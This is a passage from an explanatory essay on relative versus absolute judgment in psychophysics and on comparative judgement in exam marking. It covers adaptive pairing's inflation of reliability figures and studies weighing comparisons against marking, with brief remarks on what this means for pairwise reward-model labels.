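D = A × ln(Xₙ / Xₙ₋₁)

where Xₙ and Xₙ₋₁ are the physical magnitudes of the current and previous stimuli and A is a constant for the sense in question. If every tone is the same percentage higher than the one below, D depends only on the number of steps between the two tones, here +2.

Part of each earlier difference then carries over into the listener's perception of the current one. The step from tone 9 to tone 3 was −6, and if a tenth of it carries over, the listener perceives a rise of 2 steps as 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. When the researchers fitted the model to their main experiment, the share that carried over was 11% for the most recent earlier difference and fell to 3.5% for the fifth most recent.

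The listener adds this perceived rise to the last feedback, which was 3, and gets 4.4. The estimate is too low, so the answer 4 becomes more likely. With a carry-over of one tenth, and ignoring older differences, the estimate is always

Sₙ + 0.1 × (Sₙ₋₁ − Sₙ₋₂)

where Sₙ is the current stimulus's true number and Sₙ₋₁ and Sₙ₋₂ are the numbers of the two before it. A higher previous tone raises the estimate, which is assimilation, and a higher tone before that lowers it, which is contrast. Other models had struggled to produce both effects at once.

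The last step adds noise and turns the estimate into a whole number. The listener knows that the tone went up from 3, so only the seven answers from 4 to 10 remain possible. The model assumes that people divide a fixed capacity among the remaining answers, so it makes the noise proportional to the number of those answers. This produces the limit on information. It also helps explain why people identify the lowest and highest stimuli best, since fewer answers remain possible on average when the tone is near an end. Spacing has no effect in the basic model, because the listener measures differences in units of the experiment's step size.

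Listeners presumably know the direction of the change. In the main experiment, only 1.2% of answers were on the wrong side of the previous tone's number. Listeners who assign numbers to stimuli one at a time can therefore order successive stimuli correctly almost always, at least when feedback gives them the correct number for the previous stimulus and many of the pairs are far apart.

To test the model, Stewart and colleagues gave 19 students false feedback on 5% of trials, one step away from the truth. The students' next answers moved by an average of 0.57 steps in the direction of the false feedback. The model predicted a full step, and the researchers suggest the shift was smaller because people may also have used the tone before last as a reference. The effect also appeared when the false feedback confirmed a wrong answer. This is evidence against the rival explanation that students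 believed they had made an error and shifted their whole scale to correct it, since they had no apparent error to correct then.

An earlier experiment by Stewart and Chater is harder to explain if the previous stimulus merely biases an absolute judgment. Participants identified eight loudness levels, each presented as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed between trials, the previous sound influenced the answer less. Accuracy also fell, as one would expect if people had lost a useful reference point, whereas reducing a bias should have improved it.

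### The case against purely relative judgment

Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, found that one of the model's predictions failed. When tone 10 follows tone 1, nine answers remain possible, so the model adds a lot of noise and predicts poor accuracy. But in an experiment on line lengths, people were especially accurate after such large jumps. Brown and colleagues found settings that let the model fit this result, but these made it worse at predicting how well people told neighbouring stimuli apart.

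Stewart's (2007) reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, confirmed the pattern in three more data sets. When he fitted the model to individual trials instead of summary graphs, it did predict higher accuracy after large jumps, but it underestimated the increase. The fit improved when he assumed that people sometimes judge a stimulus against the one two trials back. Stewart acknowledged that allowing comparisons with all earlier stimuli would turn the model into one with long-term memories. Relative and absolute models could therefore be opposite ends of a continuum of how long people remember a stimulus.

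Uneven spacing raises a more basic objection to purely relative models. If three tones are 54, 60 and 62 decibels, going up one category takes 6 decibels from the first tone but only 2 from the second, so a listener cannot use a single rule to convert differences into category numbers. Brown, Marley, Dodds and Heathcote (2009) tested such sets and argued that purely relative models cannot explain how people manage them. Stewart and Matthews (2009), in *Relative Judgment and Knowledge of the Category Structure*, replied that a listener could learn a separate rule for each previous answer, such as "after a 2, a small rise means 3". Their model fitted the data about as well as SAMBA, the critics' model, with an average error in the predicted proportions correct of 0.066 against SAMBA's 0.059.

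SAMBA combines the two ideas by assuming that people remember the ends of the range and sometimes use the previous stimulus in place of one of them. By this stage, the two sides agreed that people learn the spacing of the stimuli but disagreed about whether that counts as absolute knowledge. Chandrasekaran, Srinivasan and Srivastava (2019), in *Memory of relative magnitude judgments informs absolute identification*, later proposed that people remember their judgments of the differences between successive stimuli.

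Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, asked people to make the judgments that the relative model assumes. Sixteen students saw lines of eight lengths, one at a time, and had to say how many sizes each differed from the line before, from 0 to 7. They were right only 35% of the time when the same line appeared twice in a row, and no better than chance (12.5%) for the largest differences. When the researchers used these answers to predict how well people would identify the lines, the predicted accuracy was much lower than the accuracy in a real identification task, and the usual advantage for the shortest and longest lines disappeared.

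In a separate experiment, people saw a target line surrounded by all eight lengths and picked the one that matched. Their errors followed a broadly similar pattern to those in absolute identification, with the most mistakes in the middle of the range. Guest and colleagues concluded that people probably identify a line by comparing it with a remembered set of lines. They caution that the relative model may describe an unconscious process that people cannot report, and that feedback in their task gave only the size of the jump, whereas feedback in ordinary identification gives the previous line's number.

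Despite its title, the paper offers little evidence against the kind of comparison that reward models use. A pairwise label needs only the direction of a difference. The students instead rated the size of a difference from 0 to 7, without giving its direction, and that rating is itself an absolute judgment.

If Stewart and colleagues are right, a rating is already a comparison with the previous item, and asking for explicit comparisons at least records the reference item. If judges instead hold standards in memory, training and example answers could make those standards more accurate. Neither view implies that people perceive two items more precisely when they compare them.

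### The advantage of seeing both stimuli

Part of the advantage of comparisons follows from arithmetic. Signal detection theory, like the Thurstone model, assumes that each stimulus produces a noisy impression. Suppose a weaker and a stronger tone produce equally noisy impressions whose averages are d standard deviations apart.

If a listener hears one of the two tones and must say which it was, the best strategy is to set a boundary halfway between the two average impressions. Each average is d/2 from the boundary, so the listener is right with probability Φ(d/2), where Φ is the share of a normal curve below a given point. In a two-alternative forced choice, the listener hears both tones and picks the stronger. The difference between the two impressions averages d and has a standard deviation of √2, because both impressions are noisy, so the listener is right with probability Φ(d/√2). Since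 d/√2 is √2 times d/2, the forced choice improves accuracy as much as raising d by about 41% would when judging one tone at a time.

| Gap between the tones (d) | Correct with one tone | Correct with both tones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% |

The listener's hearing is equally noisy in both tasks. The improvement comes from having two impressions instead of one. A listener who rated both tones separately on a fine and stable scale would do just as well, because the experimenter could pick the tone with the higher rating. An experiment that compares one judgment of a single item with one judgment of a pair should therefore show a √2 advantage for the pair even if people have no special ability to compare.

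An advantage larger than √2 would need another explanation, and an unstable boundary is a likely one. If the gap is 1 and the boundary drifts from trial to trial with the same standard deviation as the noise in hearing, accuracy with a single tone falls from 69% to 64%, while the forced choice stays at 76% because it needs no boundary. The advantage can also be smaller than √2 if the tones come one after the other and the listener partly forgets the first.

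In Shah and colleagues' experiments, workers in the rating group also judged both items in each pair, so the √2 advantage can't explain why comparisons had lower error for circles and piano notes. The hundredfold gap between estimating magnitudes and detecting differences is also far too large for a factor of √2 to explain.

### From tones to essays

Essays and chatbot answers vary in many properties, unlike tones or lines that vary in only one. Miller found that people convey more information about stimuli that vary in several properties, though each new property adds less than it would alone. Pitch alone gave 2.5 bits and loudness alone gave 2.3, but the two together gave 3.1 rather than their sum of 4.8. When tones varied in six properties and listeners rated each one separately, the total reached 7.2 bits, equivalent to about 150 categories. This averages 1.2 bits per property, or slightly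 more than two levels of each.

A marking scheme with separate scores for accuracy, structure and style might therefore record more information than a single overall mark. But the higher totals measure how well people identify a stimulus, and Miller's experiments did not test judgments of overall quality. A reader who can tell hundreds of essays apart may still be able to sort them into only a few levels of overall quality.

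Sequence effects probably carry over to examiners and chatbot raters, at least in part. Malmberg and Annis (2012), in *On the Relationship Between Memory and Perception*, review evidence that these effects also occur in recognition tests, in which people decide whether they have met an item before. Their study concerns memory, not judgments of quality, but it suggests that the effects are not limited to simple sensations. According to Stewart and colleagues, people's previous answers influence them more when experimenters withhold feedback, and assimilation extends to items further back. Examiners and chatbot raters rarely learn a correct score after each item, so one generous mark could raise several later ones.

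The case for comparisons is harder to extend from tones to essays. A listener comparing two tones has to notice one difference, but a reader comparing two essays may have to weigh one essay's better argument against the other's better prose. The reader doesn't need a stable marking scale to choose between them, but still has to decide how much each quality matters, and may decide differently for the next pair.

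Length matters too. A judge can look back and forth between two lines or two short chatbot answers on one screen. With two long essays, the judge has to remember the first while reading the second, which is closer to the task that students found so difficult in the study by Guest and colleagues.

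## Comparative judgement in exam marking and its reliability figures

In *Let's stop marking exams* (2004), Alastair Pollitt, then at the Cambridge exam board, proposed that boards replace marking with comparisons. He argued that a board's basic job is to put students' performances in order of overall quality and hold the standard constant from year to year. Marking does this indirectly, by adding up many small judgments. It also requires questions that hundreds of markers will mark the same way, even if other questions would test the subject better. Pollitt also saw no reason why a sum of small marks should match a good overall judgment.

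Examiners could instead rate whole scripts against written descriptions of each grade. Pollitt objected to this on grounds from psychophysics, quoting the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that "All judgments are comparisons of one thing with another." On this view, an examiner who rates a script compares it with others they remember or imagine, and those scripts differ from examiner to examiner. Laming also held that direct ratings reliably separate only about five categories. Pollitt reasoned that if examiners compare anyway, they should compare two real scripts, so that each examiner's personal standard cancels out. Thurstone's law then turns their choices into a scale.

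Psychophysics supports only part of this argument. Laming's claim is one side of an unresolved dispute over absolute identification. The limit of five categories applies to a single rating of a whole script, so it is no argument against ordinary marking, which adds up many small marks and can separate far more levels. Pollitt also noted that Thurstone's scales came from instant reactions, such as which of two tastes people prefer, and that he had not been sure professionals' considered judgments would be consistent enough. His confidence came from more than ten years of studies in which exam boards had used comparisons to check whether similar exams had equal standards. Buckley and Kimbell, who support the method, write in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that much of the research leaves the cognitive basis of the judgments largely implicit.

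### A session with 564 geography essays

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, tried the method on a random sample of 564 essays on flood management from an AS-level geography exam, which English students usually take at 17. They removed the marks and anything that could identify the students.

Twenty-three teachers and examiners served as judges. Sixteen attended a training day and seven had a telephone briefing of about 40 minutes. The judges had no mark scheme. They read two short official statements of what matters in geography, and for each pair they decided which essay showed a higher level of development in those things. They worked online over 15 days, at times that suited them, and could leave a short comment after each choice. Half of the choices took less than 133 seconds.

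The judges made 3,519 choices, about 153 each, which covered 2.2% of the 158,766 possible pairs. Each essay took part in about 12.5 comparisons. The software repeatedly fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the choices to give each essay a score in logits. If two essays are one logit apart, the higher-scoring one has odds of about 2.7 to 1 of being chosen. The final scores ran from −12.7 to 10.5.

The researchers then looked for misfit, meaning choices that the fitted scores don't explain. If the model gave the winning script a probability p of winning, the size of the surprise is

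√((1 − p) / p)

Pollitt gives an example in which a judge preferred a script with only a 0.086 probability of winning. The surprise of that choice is √(0.914 / 0.086) = 3.26. Whitehouse and Pollitt counted a choice as a misfit if its surprise was above 2, meaning the winner had less than a 20% chance. Only 61 of the 3,519 choices were misfits. Averaging the squared surprises for each judge, with more weight on close pairs, shows who disagrees with the others. Four judges stood out, and three of them had no relevant examining experience. The same calculation for each essay identified twenty that divided the judges. An exam board could send such essays to senior judges, and could retrain or remove a judge who often disagrees with the rest.

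### How the adaptive version chooses pairs

Pollitt expected examiners' time to be the main obstacle. He estimated in 2004 that the time they spend marking an A-level script would allow about 10 comparisons per script, whereas about 25 would always be enough. Comparisons between scripts of similar quality are the most informative, so he proposed using early results to find such pairs. He thought this method, known as adaptive comparative judgement (ACJ), would reduce the number of comparisons needed to under 20 per script.

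Researchers at Goldsmiths, University of London, built the first working system with Pollitt and a software company. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) traces the system to a trial with paper portfolios. Six judges sat round a table with 20 portfolios and often had to wait for one that somebody else was reading. Putting the portfolios on a website solved the problem. In the main trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of students' design work.

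The software paired the portfolios at random in the first round. For the next three rounds it matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that it estimated scores and looked for pairs about 0.67 logits apart, where the better portfolio should win two times out of three. Such a pair gives 90% as much information as an even match, and the judges found the difference large enough to see. In the geography session, the software switched to estimated scores after three rounds. From then on it also kept one essay from each pair for the judge's next comparison, so the judge had only one new essay to read.

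### Two ways to measure reliability

The usual reliability figure for these sessions is scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in the scores that is not estimation error:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

Scale separation reliability (SSR) is (SD² − MSE) / SD², where SD is the standard deviation of the fitted scores and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the geography session, SD was 4.96 and the square root of MSE was 0.81, so SSR was (24.60 − 0.66) / 24.60, or 0.97. The design portfolios had an SSR of 0.95.

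Calculating SSR does not involve repeating any judgments. Both SD and MSE come from a single fit of the model, so SSR will be too high if the model overestimates the spread of the scores or underestimates their errors.

Split-halves reliability tests more directly whether other judges would produce the same scores. In the procedure described in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), the researcher randomly divides the judges into two groups, fits the model to each group's choices separately, and correlates the two sets of scores. The researcher repeats this for 100 or 1,000 random divisions and reports the mean or median correlation.

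This figure underestimates the reliability of the whole session because each set of scores uses only half the data. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), estimates what the correlation r would be with twice as much data. For example, 0.79 becomes 0.88. The formula comes from the theory of multi-question tests, so it is approximate here, but Kinnear and colleagues found that it brought split-halves figures closer to SSR.

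The two measures can also differ because SSR does not account for which judge made each choice. If one judge makes hundreds of comparisons using an unusual idea of quality, the formula treats them all as independent evidence. In one session analysed by Kinnear and colleagues, which had only nine novice judges, SSR was 0.76 and split-halves reliability was 0.26. Each half contains only half the data, but correcting for this with the Spearman-Brown formula raises the lower figure only to 0.41, so the smaller amount of data does not explain most of the gap.

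### Why adaptive pairing inflates the figure

Suppose that all the essays are equally good and the judges choose by tossing coins. Some essays will still win three of their first four comparisons. If their opponents have an average score of 0, the model puts these essays at about 1.1 logits, the natural logarithm of odds of 3 to 1. Adaptive pairing then matches early winners with other early winners. If an essay wins three quarters of its comparisons against opponents with scores of 1, the model puts it at 2.1. Those opponents' scores also come from luck, so the model is adding the effect of their luck to the essay's own. Unlucky essays move down in the same way, so the scores spread further apart.

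The stretching raises SSR. If SD² is 1 and MSE is 0.5, SSR is 0.5. Doubling every score raises SD² to 4. If the standard errors stay the same, SSR becomes 3.5 / 4, or 0.875, although the order of the essays hasn't changed.

Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, used simulations to show that adaptive pairing could substantially inflate SSR. Even random choices could produce values above 0.8, which is high by the usual standards. The true reliability was zero in those simulations, because random choices contain no information about quality.

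This makes the geography results look suspicious. With a standard deviation of 4.96 logits, an essay one standard deviation above the average should lose to an average essay only about once in 144 comparisons. Teachers are unlikely to agree that closely about geography essays. The judges' decisions also deviated from the model less than expected, with an average misfit of 0.78 instead of 1. Whitehouse and Pollitt found this unsurprising because the process is meant to produce agreement, but the scores may also have been fitted to chance results.

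Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, measured the inflation on real exam essays by comparing an adaptive session with one that used random pairs. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, they used 150 diary entries or blogs from a 2014 exam for GCSE English, which students take at 16, and a separate group of examiners judged each session. For a subset of the essays, the researchers also collected comparisons of every essay with every other. Earlier results can't affect the pairing in this all-play-all design, so it shows how far adaptive pairing had stretched the scale.

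The adaptive session had a reported SSR of 0.97. Correcting for the stretch reduced it to 0.82, and the session with random pairs had an SSR of 0.70. The final figures were slightly higher, at 0.84 for the adaptive session and 0.72 for the random one. Error therefore made up about 16% of the variance in the adaptive scores, not the 3% implied by the reported SSR. If the standard errors were right, the adaptive scale was more than twice as wide as it should have been.

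Even after the correction, the adaptive session had the higher reliability. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with the marks the principal examiner had given to the same essays and to a different set of essays. Some of the difference between the sessions may come from the examiners, since different people judged each one.

Hamilton and Tawn point out that researchers use reliability figures to decide how many comparisons to collect and to choose between methods of pairing. An inflated figure can therefore lead researchers to stop collecting comparisons too early and to favour the pairing method that inflated it.

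### The developers' reply

Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, found a similar problem in its work with the International Baccalaureate. Kimbell reports that two teams of judges ranked the same theory of knowledge essays. SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' results correlated at only 0.64. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.95 and measured the same thing, the correlation should have been about 0.95. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in what the teams valued. Two earlier mathematics studies using the same software came much closer, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 against an SSR of around 0.9.

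Camila Rangel-Smith and Declan Lynch, working for the company, simulated judging sessions with 100 items and 40 rounds, and ran each set-up 40 times. Scale separation reliability (SSR) was too high for about the first ten rounds under every set-up, and adaptive pairing made the error worse when judges were inconsistent. Random pairing had less bias but was slower. When judges could discriminate well, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner.

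Rangel-Smith and Lynch recommended keeping the two items in each pair at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart, instead of the original 0.67. They advised users not to trust scale separation reliability (SSR) until a session had run for at least 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Bramley told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 was sensible and that 15 rounds should then remove the inflation in SSR, but he also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using.

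The table uses the information formula for the Bradley-Terry model to show how much information a comparison gives, as a share of what an even match would give. It assumes that quality follows a normal curve and that the software already has the scores. Rangel-Smith and Lynch associated a standard deviation of 1.9 logits with inexperienced judges and 6.6 with experts.

| How the software chooses pairs | Standard deviation of 1.9 | Standard deviation of 6.6 |
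|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 17% |
| 1.5 logits apart | 60% | 60% |
| 2.5 logits apart | 28% | 28% |

With a standard deviation of 6.6, pairs 1.5 logits apart give more than three times as much information as random pairs. With a standard deviation of 1.9, they give only about a fifth more, and pairs 2.5 logits apart give less than random ones. Bramley considered 1.9 realistic. Kinnear and colleagues give a typical range of 1.5 to 3.5, and 6.6 would imply even more lopsided results than the geography scores. We can't use earlier adaptive sessions to decide which value is right, because inflation would have widened their scales too. For most sets of essays, the safer version of adaptive pairing probably saves much less work than Pollitt hoped.

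Kimbell replied to Bramley that adaptivity is a matter of degree, and that software should keep some of adaptivity's efficiency while controlling the bias in early rounds. RM Education, which bought the software, adopted the recommended changes in its product RM Compare. RM Compare's article *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar* accepts that the concerns were real and reports that later work on spoken language found strong split-halves reliability alongside high SSR. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but split-halves figures are the right kind of evidence. No More Marking, the largest comparative judgement platform, stopped investigating adaptive pairing for its own system, according to Hamilton and Tawn.

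RM Compare's *Adaptivity* explains that administrators can end a session once it reaches the reliability they want. Even with better pairing, stopping this way tends to inflate the reported SSR, because SSR varies by chance from round to round and the session is likely to stop when it happens to be high.

### How many comparisons a script needs

A 2019 meta-analysis by San Verhavert and colleagues avoided the inflation problem by using only non-adaptive sessions. It covered 49 educational assessments, all from one platform. Among the characteristics that Kinnear and colleagues describe from the study, including the numbers of scripts and judges, only the number of comparisons per script was significantly related to SSR. An SSR of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 required 26 to 37.

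Kinnear and colleagues examined whether this advice held more widely. They found 102 eligible papers and obtained the original data from 33 of them. Authors who replied pointed them to eight more reports. With these included, the data covered 101 judging sessions, three quarters of them from education. In the others, people compared things such as cold-brew coffees, images of solar eruptions and the value of Brazilian government ministries.

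Across all 101 sessions, the median SSR was 0.91 and the median split-halves reliability was 0.79. SSR exceeded 0.70, the usual threshold for acceptable reliability, in 96 sessions, but split-halves reliability exceeded it in only 68. The comparison between designs also showed inflated SSR. Among sessions with fewer than 52 comparisons per item, SSR averaged 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive ones.

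The researchers based their guidance on the 64 sessions that were definitely non-adaptive. They split each session's judges into two groups and compared one group's SSR with the correlation between the groups, so that both measures used equal amounts of data. When SSR was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of 35 sessions. They therefore recommend a minimum acceptable SSR of 0.8 rather than 0.7.

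To reach a reliability of 0.8, Jones and Davies advise collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are scripts. Their guideline of ten per script is easy to confuse with Verhavert and colleagues' figures because the two groups count differently. Each comparison involves two scripts, so under this guideline each script takes part in about 20 comparisons. The table gives both groups' figures in the same unit.

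| Target SSR | Source | Comparisons each script takes part in | Total for 100 scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Verhavert and colleagues | 10 to 14 | 500 to 700 |
| 0.80 | Kinnear and colleagues | 20 or more | 1,000 or more |
| 0.90 | Verhavert and colleagues | 26 to 37 | 1,300 to 1,850 |

For new or unusual uses, Kinnear and colleagues suggest doubling their recommended number of comparisons and reporting split-halves reliability. The number of comparisons explained only 28% of the variation in scale separation reliability (SSR), so following the guideline doesn't guarantee high reliability. When members of the public compared coffees, ice creams and pizzas, SSR was below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item, probably because their tastes differ.

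### The reliability claims that survive

The best-supported claim is that when a group of judges compares random pairs of scripts, with about 20 comparisons per script, its scores will usually correlate above 0.7 with those of another group of similar size. Even at that correlation, many students could change places in the ranking.

The figures of 0.95 and 0.97 from early adaptive sessions are not trustworthy estimates of reliability. The true values could still be respectable, as the corrected 0.84 for GCSE English was, but finding them would take a second team of judges or an all-play-all check, not SSR alone. Adaptive pairing can save work, as Pollitt claimed, but how much depends on how widely the scripts vary and how well the judges can tell them apart.

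SSR measures the reliability of scores that pool many judgments, not of individual comparisons, and most of that reliability comes from the pooling. Applying the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula to any row of the table above gives an estimated reliability of roughly 0.2 for scores based on a single comparison per script, which means that about four fifths of the variance would be error. A pairwise label for a reward model is also a single comparison, so its reliability can't be inferred from the high reliability of pooled essay scores.

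## Whether comparing scripts beats marking them

Whitehouse and Pollitt compared the reliability of their geography session, 0.97, with a figure of 0.59 for ordinary marking, the correlation between markers on a similar question, to show how well the session had gone. But the 0.97 is for scores that pool about 12.5 views of each essay, not for a single examiner's marks as the 0.59 is, and adaptive pairing had probably inflated it. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the marks of twelve examiners who correlate at 0.59 would give a reliability of about 0.95 without any comparisons.

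A fair test would give both methods the same scripts, judges with similar experience, and the same total examiner time, since a quicker method allows more judgments per script. It would also need a criterion from outside both methods, such as the same students' results in another exam. Reliability can't serve as the criterion, because the two methods' scores are on different scales and because judges can agree and still be wrong.

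The geography study used the same scripts for both methods but had no outside criterion. Its comparative judgement scores correlated at 0.63 with the marks from the real exam, which Whitehouse and Pollitt considered very low. But if a single mark has a reliability of 0.59, even a perfect measure of the same quality could correlate with it at no more than √0.59, or about 0.77. The remaining gap between 0.77 and 0.63 could come from errors in the comparisons or from a real difference in what judges and markers rewarded.

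Whitehouse and Pollitt estimated that 60 judges could compare the answers to one essay question from all 23,000 or so entries in nearly 15 hours each. At 133 seconds per comparison, that allows only about one comparison per essay. Their own session used more than six per essay, and doing the same for all the entries would take each judge about 88 hours.

### Marking, ranking and comparing history answers

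Holmes, Black and Morin's *Rank ordering versus marking*, a study for England's exam regulator Ofqual, came closer to a fair test. It used one AS-level history question from each of three exam boards, with 60 answers to each. Between 12 and 15 examiners per question ordered the answers in two ways. In one task, each examiner ranked all 60 answers, with six or seven example answers already in place as reference points. In the other, they compared pairs on screen. Six to eight examiners had already marked the answers with the official mark scheme in a separate study.

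The ranking task tests unusually directly whether people compare better than they rate, because it compares one examiner's ranking with one examiner's marks, without pooling results across examiners. On average, an examiner's ranking correlated at 0.59 with the principal examiner's, and the order implied by a marker's marks correlated at 0.57. Agreement among all the examiners was 0.52 for ranking and 0.53 for marking. Neither difference was statistically significant. Most of the people ranking had never marked that paper, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The eight who had marked it agreed better with the principal examiner than the others did (0.66 against 0.58), but that difference could also be due to chance.

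Holmes and colleagues compared every method against the same measure, the students' marks on their other history paper. When they pooled all the examiners' judgments, each method's average correlation with those marks across the three questions was between 0.56 and 0.58.

The researchers did see a possible saving in time. On one question, about five comparisons per answer predicted the other paper as well as the average of two markers did. Since each five-minute comparison covers two answers, that is 12.5 minutes per answer, against an estimated 30 minutes for marking it twice. But nobody had timed the marking. The researchers assumed it took about as long as the ranking, which examiners recalled as roughly 15 minutes per answer. The saving would disappear if marking an answer once took less than about six minutes, which is possible for a question worth only 12 marks. Five comparisons per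 answer was also close to the point at which the statistical model stopped fitting the data, so an exam board would need to collect more comparisons to be safe.

### Turning marks into comparisons

In ordinary marking, one examiner usually sees each script, and the student receives that examiner's mark unadjusted. In comparative judgement, many examiners see each script, they make a simpler decision, and a statistical model combines their decisions. Because the methods differ in several ways, Tom Benton and Tom Gallacher asked, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, whether the benefit comes from comparing at all.

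They used the 150 GCSE English essays from the test of adaptive pairing, which 17 other examiners had also marked. They took the session with random pairs and replaced each judge with a marker. For example, where judge 1 had compared essays 131 and 20, they looked up marker 1's marks for those two essays and recorded a win for the one with the higher mark. If the marks were equal, they chose a winner at random. They then fitted scores to these artificial comparisons. The artificial session had the same pairs, number of judgments and analysis as the real one, but its results came from marks instead of direct comparisons.

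The researchers judged each set of scores by how well it correlated with two of the students' other English results. One was for a written task that their schools had set and marked for English Language, and the other was for their whole English Literature qualification. For the "adjusted" marks in the table, the researchers had removed differences in severity and spread between markers.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Minutes per essay | Correlation with Language task | Correlation with Literature |
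|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 1 | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted | 1 | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Two marks, adjusted | 2 | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 13.4 | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons made from marks | 13.4 | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Average of 17 marks | 17 | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

The real comparisons predicted the other results better than a single mark did, but the artificial comparisons did about as well as the real ones. Averaging probably explains this. A single mark includes whatever that examiner misread or overvalued, but when a dozen examiners see the same essay, many of their errors cancel. Comparative judgement includes this averaging because about 13 judges see each essay. Marking can get the same benefit by adding a second marker and adjusting for each marker's severity, which here took 14 minutes per essay, compared with 23.5 for comparative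 judgement.

The judges made decisions about as good as the markers' in a quarter of the time per essay. Each comparison took 3.5 minutes and covered two essays, whereas each mark took about seven minutes and covered one. The judges lost this advantage because they needed so many comparisons to build a scale.

The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, but double marking would have taken as long as the comparisons only if each mark had taken nearly 12 minutes. Unlike the markers, the judges had experience of marking this paper, which should have favoured the comparisons. Each correlation is based on fewer than 130 students, so differences of a few hundredths between them could easily be due to chance.

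Steedle and Ferrara (2016), in *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, had earlier compared the method with rubric scoring, in which scorers rate essays against written criteria. They also found that comparisons predicted other results better than ordinary scores did, by a margin that Benton and Gallacher describe as similar to their own. In the GCSE data, adding a second marker and adjusting for markers' severity closed that gap, so an advantage over single, unadjusted scores is weak evidence that comparing scripts is better than marking them.

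Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published comparative judgement studies using raw scores instead of modelled ones, and found lower reliability and validity in only about a fifth of cases. The statistical model therefore seems to contribute little in most studies. This leaves pooling as the main explanation, along with the fact that a judge's severity cancels out in comparisons even without a model.

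### Quick ratings with the same amount of time

If pooling is what matters, a faster way of marking might do better than either method. Walland and Benton (2026) tested this with GCSE English examiners in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*. Examiners normally decide which level of the mark scheme an essay has reached, then choose an exact mark within it. In the quick version, they chose only a level from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and another from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy, then added the two.

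Fifteen examiners compared pairs of essays and ranked essays in packs of ten. Ten of the examiners also gave quick ratings. Each method used a different set of 150 essays, so that examiners would not speed up on essays they had already read, and the sets had the same spread of marks. Software recorded how long the examiners took. The study checked each method's results against the students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

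| Method | Views of each essay | Hours per 1,000 essays | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick ratings | 1 | 52 | 0.62 |
| Comparisons | 4 | 122 | 0.61 |
| One detailed mark | 1 | 149 | 0.60 to 0.64 |
| Ranking in packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.58 |
| Quick ratings | 3 | 157 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 6 | 183 | 0.66 |
| Comparisons | 10 | 304 | 0.71 |
| Comparisons | 18.7 | 568 | 0.74 |

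Three quick ratings took about as long as one detailed mark and predicted the other essay significantly better. Comparisons needed nearly twice as long to reach the same correlation. Comparisons therefore did not give a more accurate scale for the same effort here, and this is the closest that exam research comes to testing whether they do.

The differences between quick ratings and comparisons were not statistically significant, though, partly because the methods used different essays. The times also leave out training and supervision, which comparisons may need less of. Examiners' speeds varied widely, with median times per pair ranging from 38 seconds to about six and a half minutes, so another group's times could be quite different. Walland and Benton also report a follow-up in which judges scored the other essay by comparison instead of marking it. Comparisons predicted these scores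 as well as they had predicted the marks, which suggests that using marks as the criterion had not favoured marking.

Cambridge, which runs exams that rely on marking, published both this study and the one that turned marks into comparisons, and Benton worked on both. Ofqual's study gives some independent support, since its examiners agreed no better when ranking than when marking, but its time estimate favours ranking.

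Both methods are much faster with short answers. In *A comparative judgement approach to teacher assessment* (McMahon and Jones, 2015), a study of school science, a comparison took 33 seconds and marking one script took 51. Because each comparison covers two scripts, judges could view every script about three times in the time it takes to mark them all once. Researchers now recommend 20 views per script, which would take more than six times as long as marking once.

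### The dispute over validity

*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) questions the two main reasons supporters give for the method. One is that people are better at comparing than rating. Kelly and colleagues observe that papers on comparative judgement often repeat this claim but rarely cite anyone except Thurstone and Laming, whose work does not extend easily to exam scripts. Thurstone studied instant reactions, as Pollitt had acknowledged, and doubted that his method suited very varied items. Laming wrote that all judgments are comparisons, but warned that "these judgments are little better than ordinal". He argued that exams should use only questions that people can mark objectively.

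Supporters also argue that comparative judgment is valid because its scores express the shared view of experts. Pollitt argued that there could be no better evidence of validity than many judges agreeing on which piece of work is better. Kelly and colleagues call this the "intrinsic validity" argument and object that its supporters rarely say who counts as an expert. Pollitt suggested that even parents, politicians and journalists could judge, and that organisers could leave out their judgments if they disagreed too much with everyone else's. Kelly and colleagues point out that removing judges for disagreeing conflicts with the claim that the method values a range of expert views.

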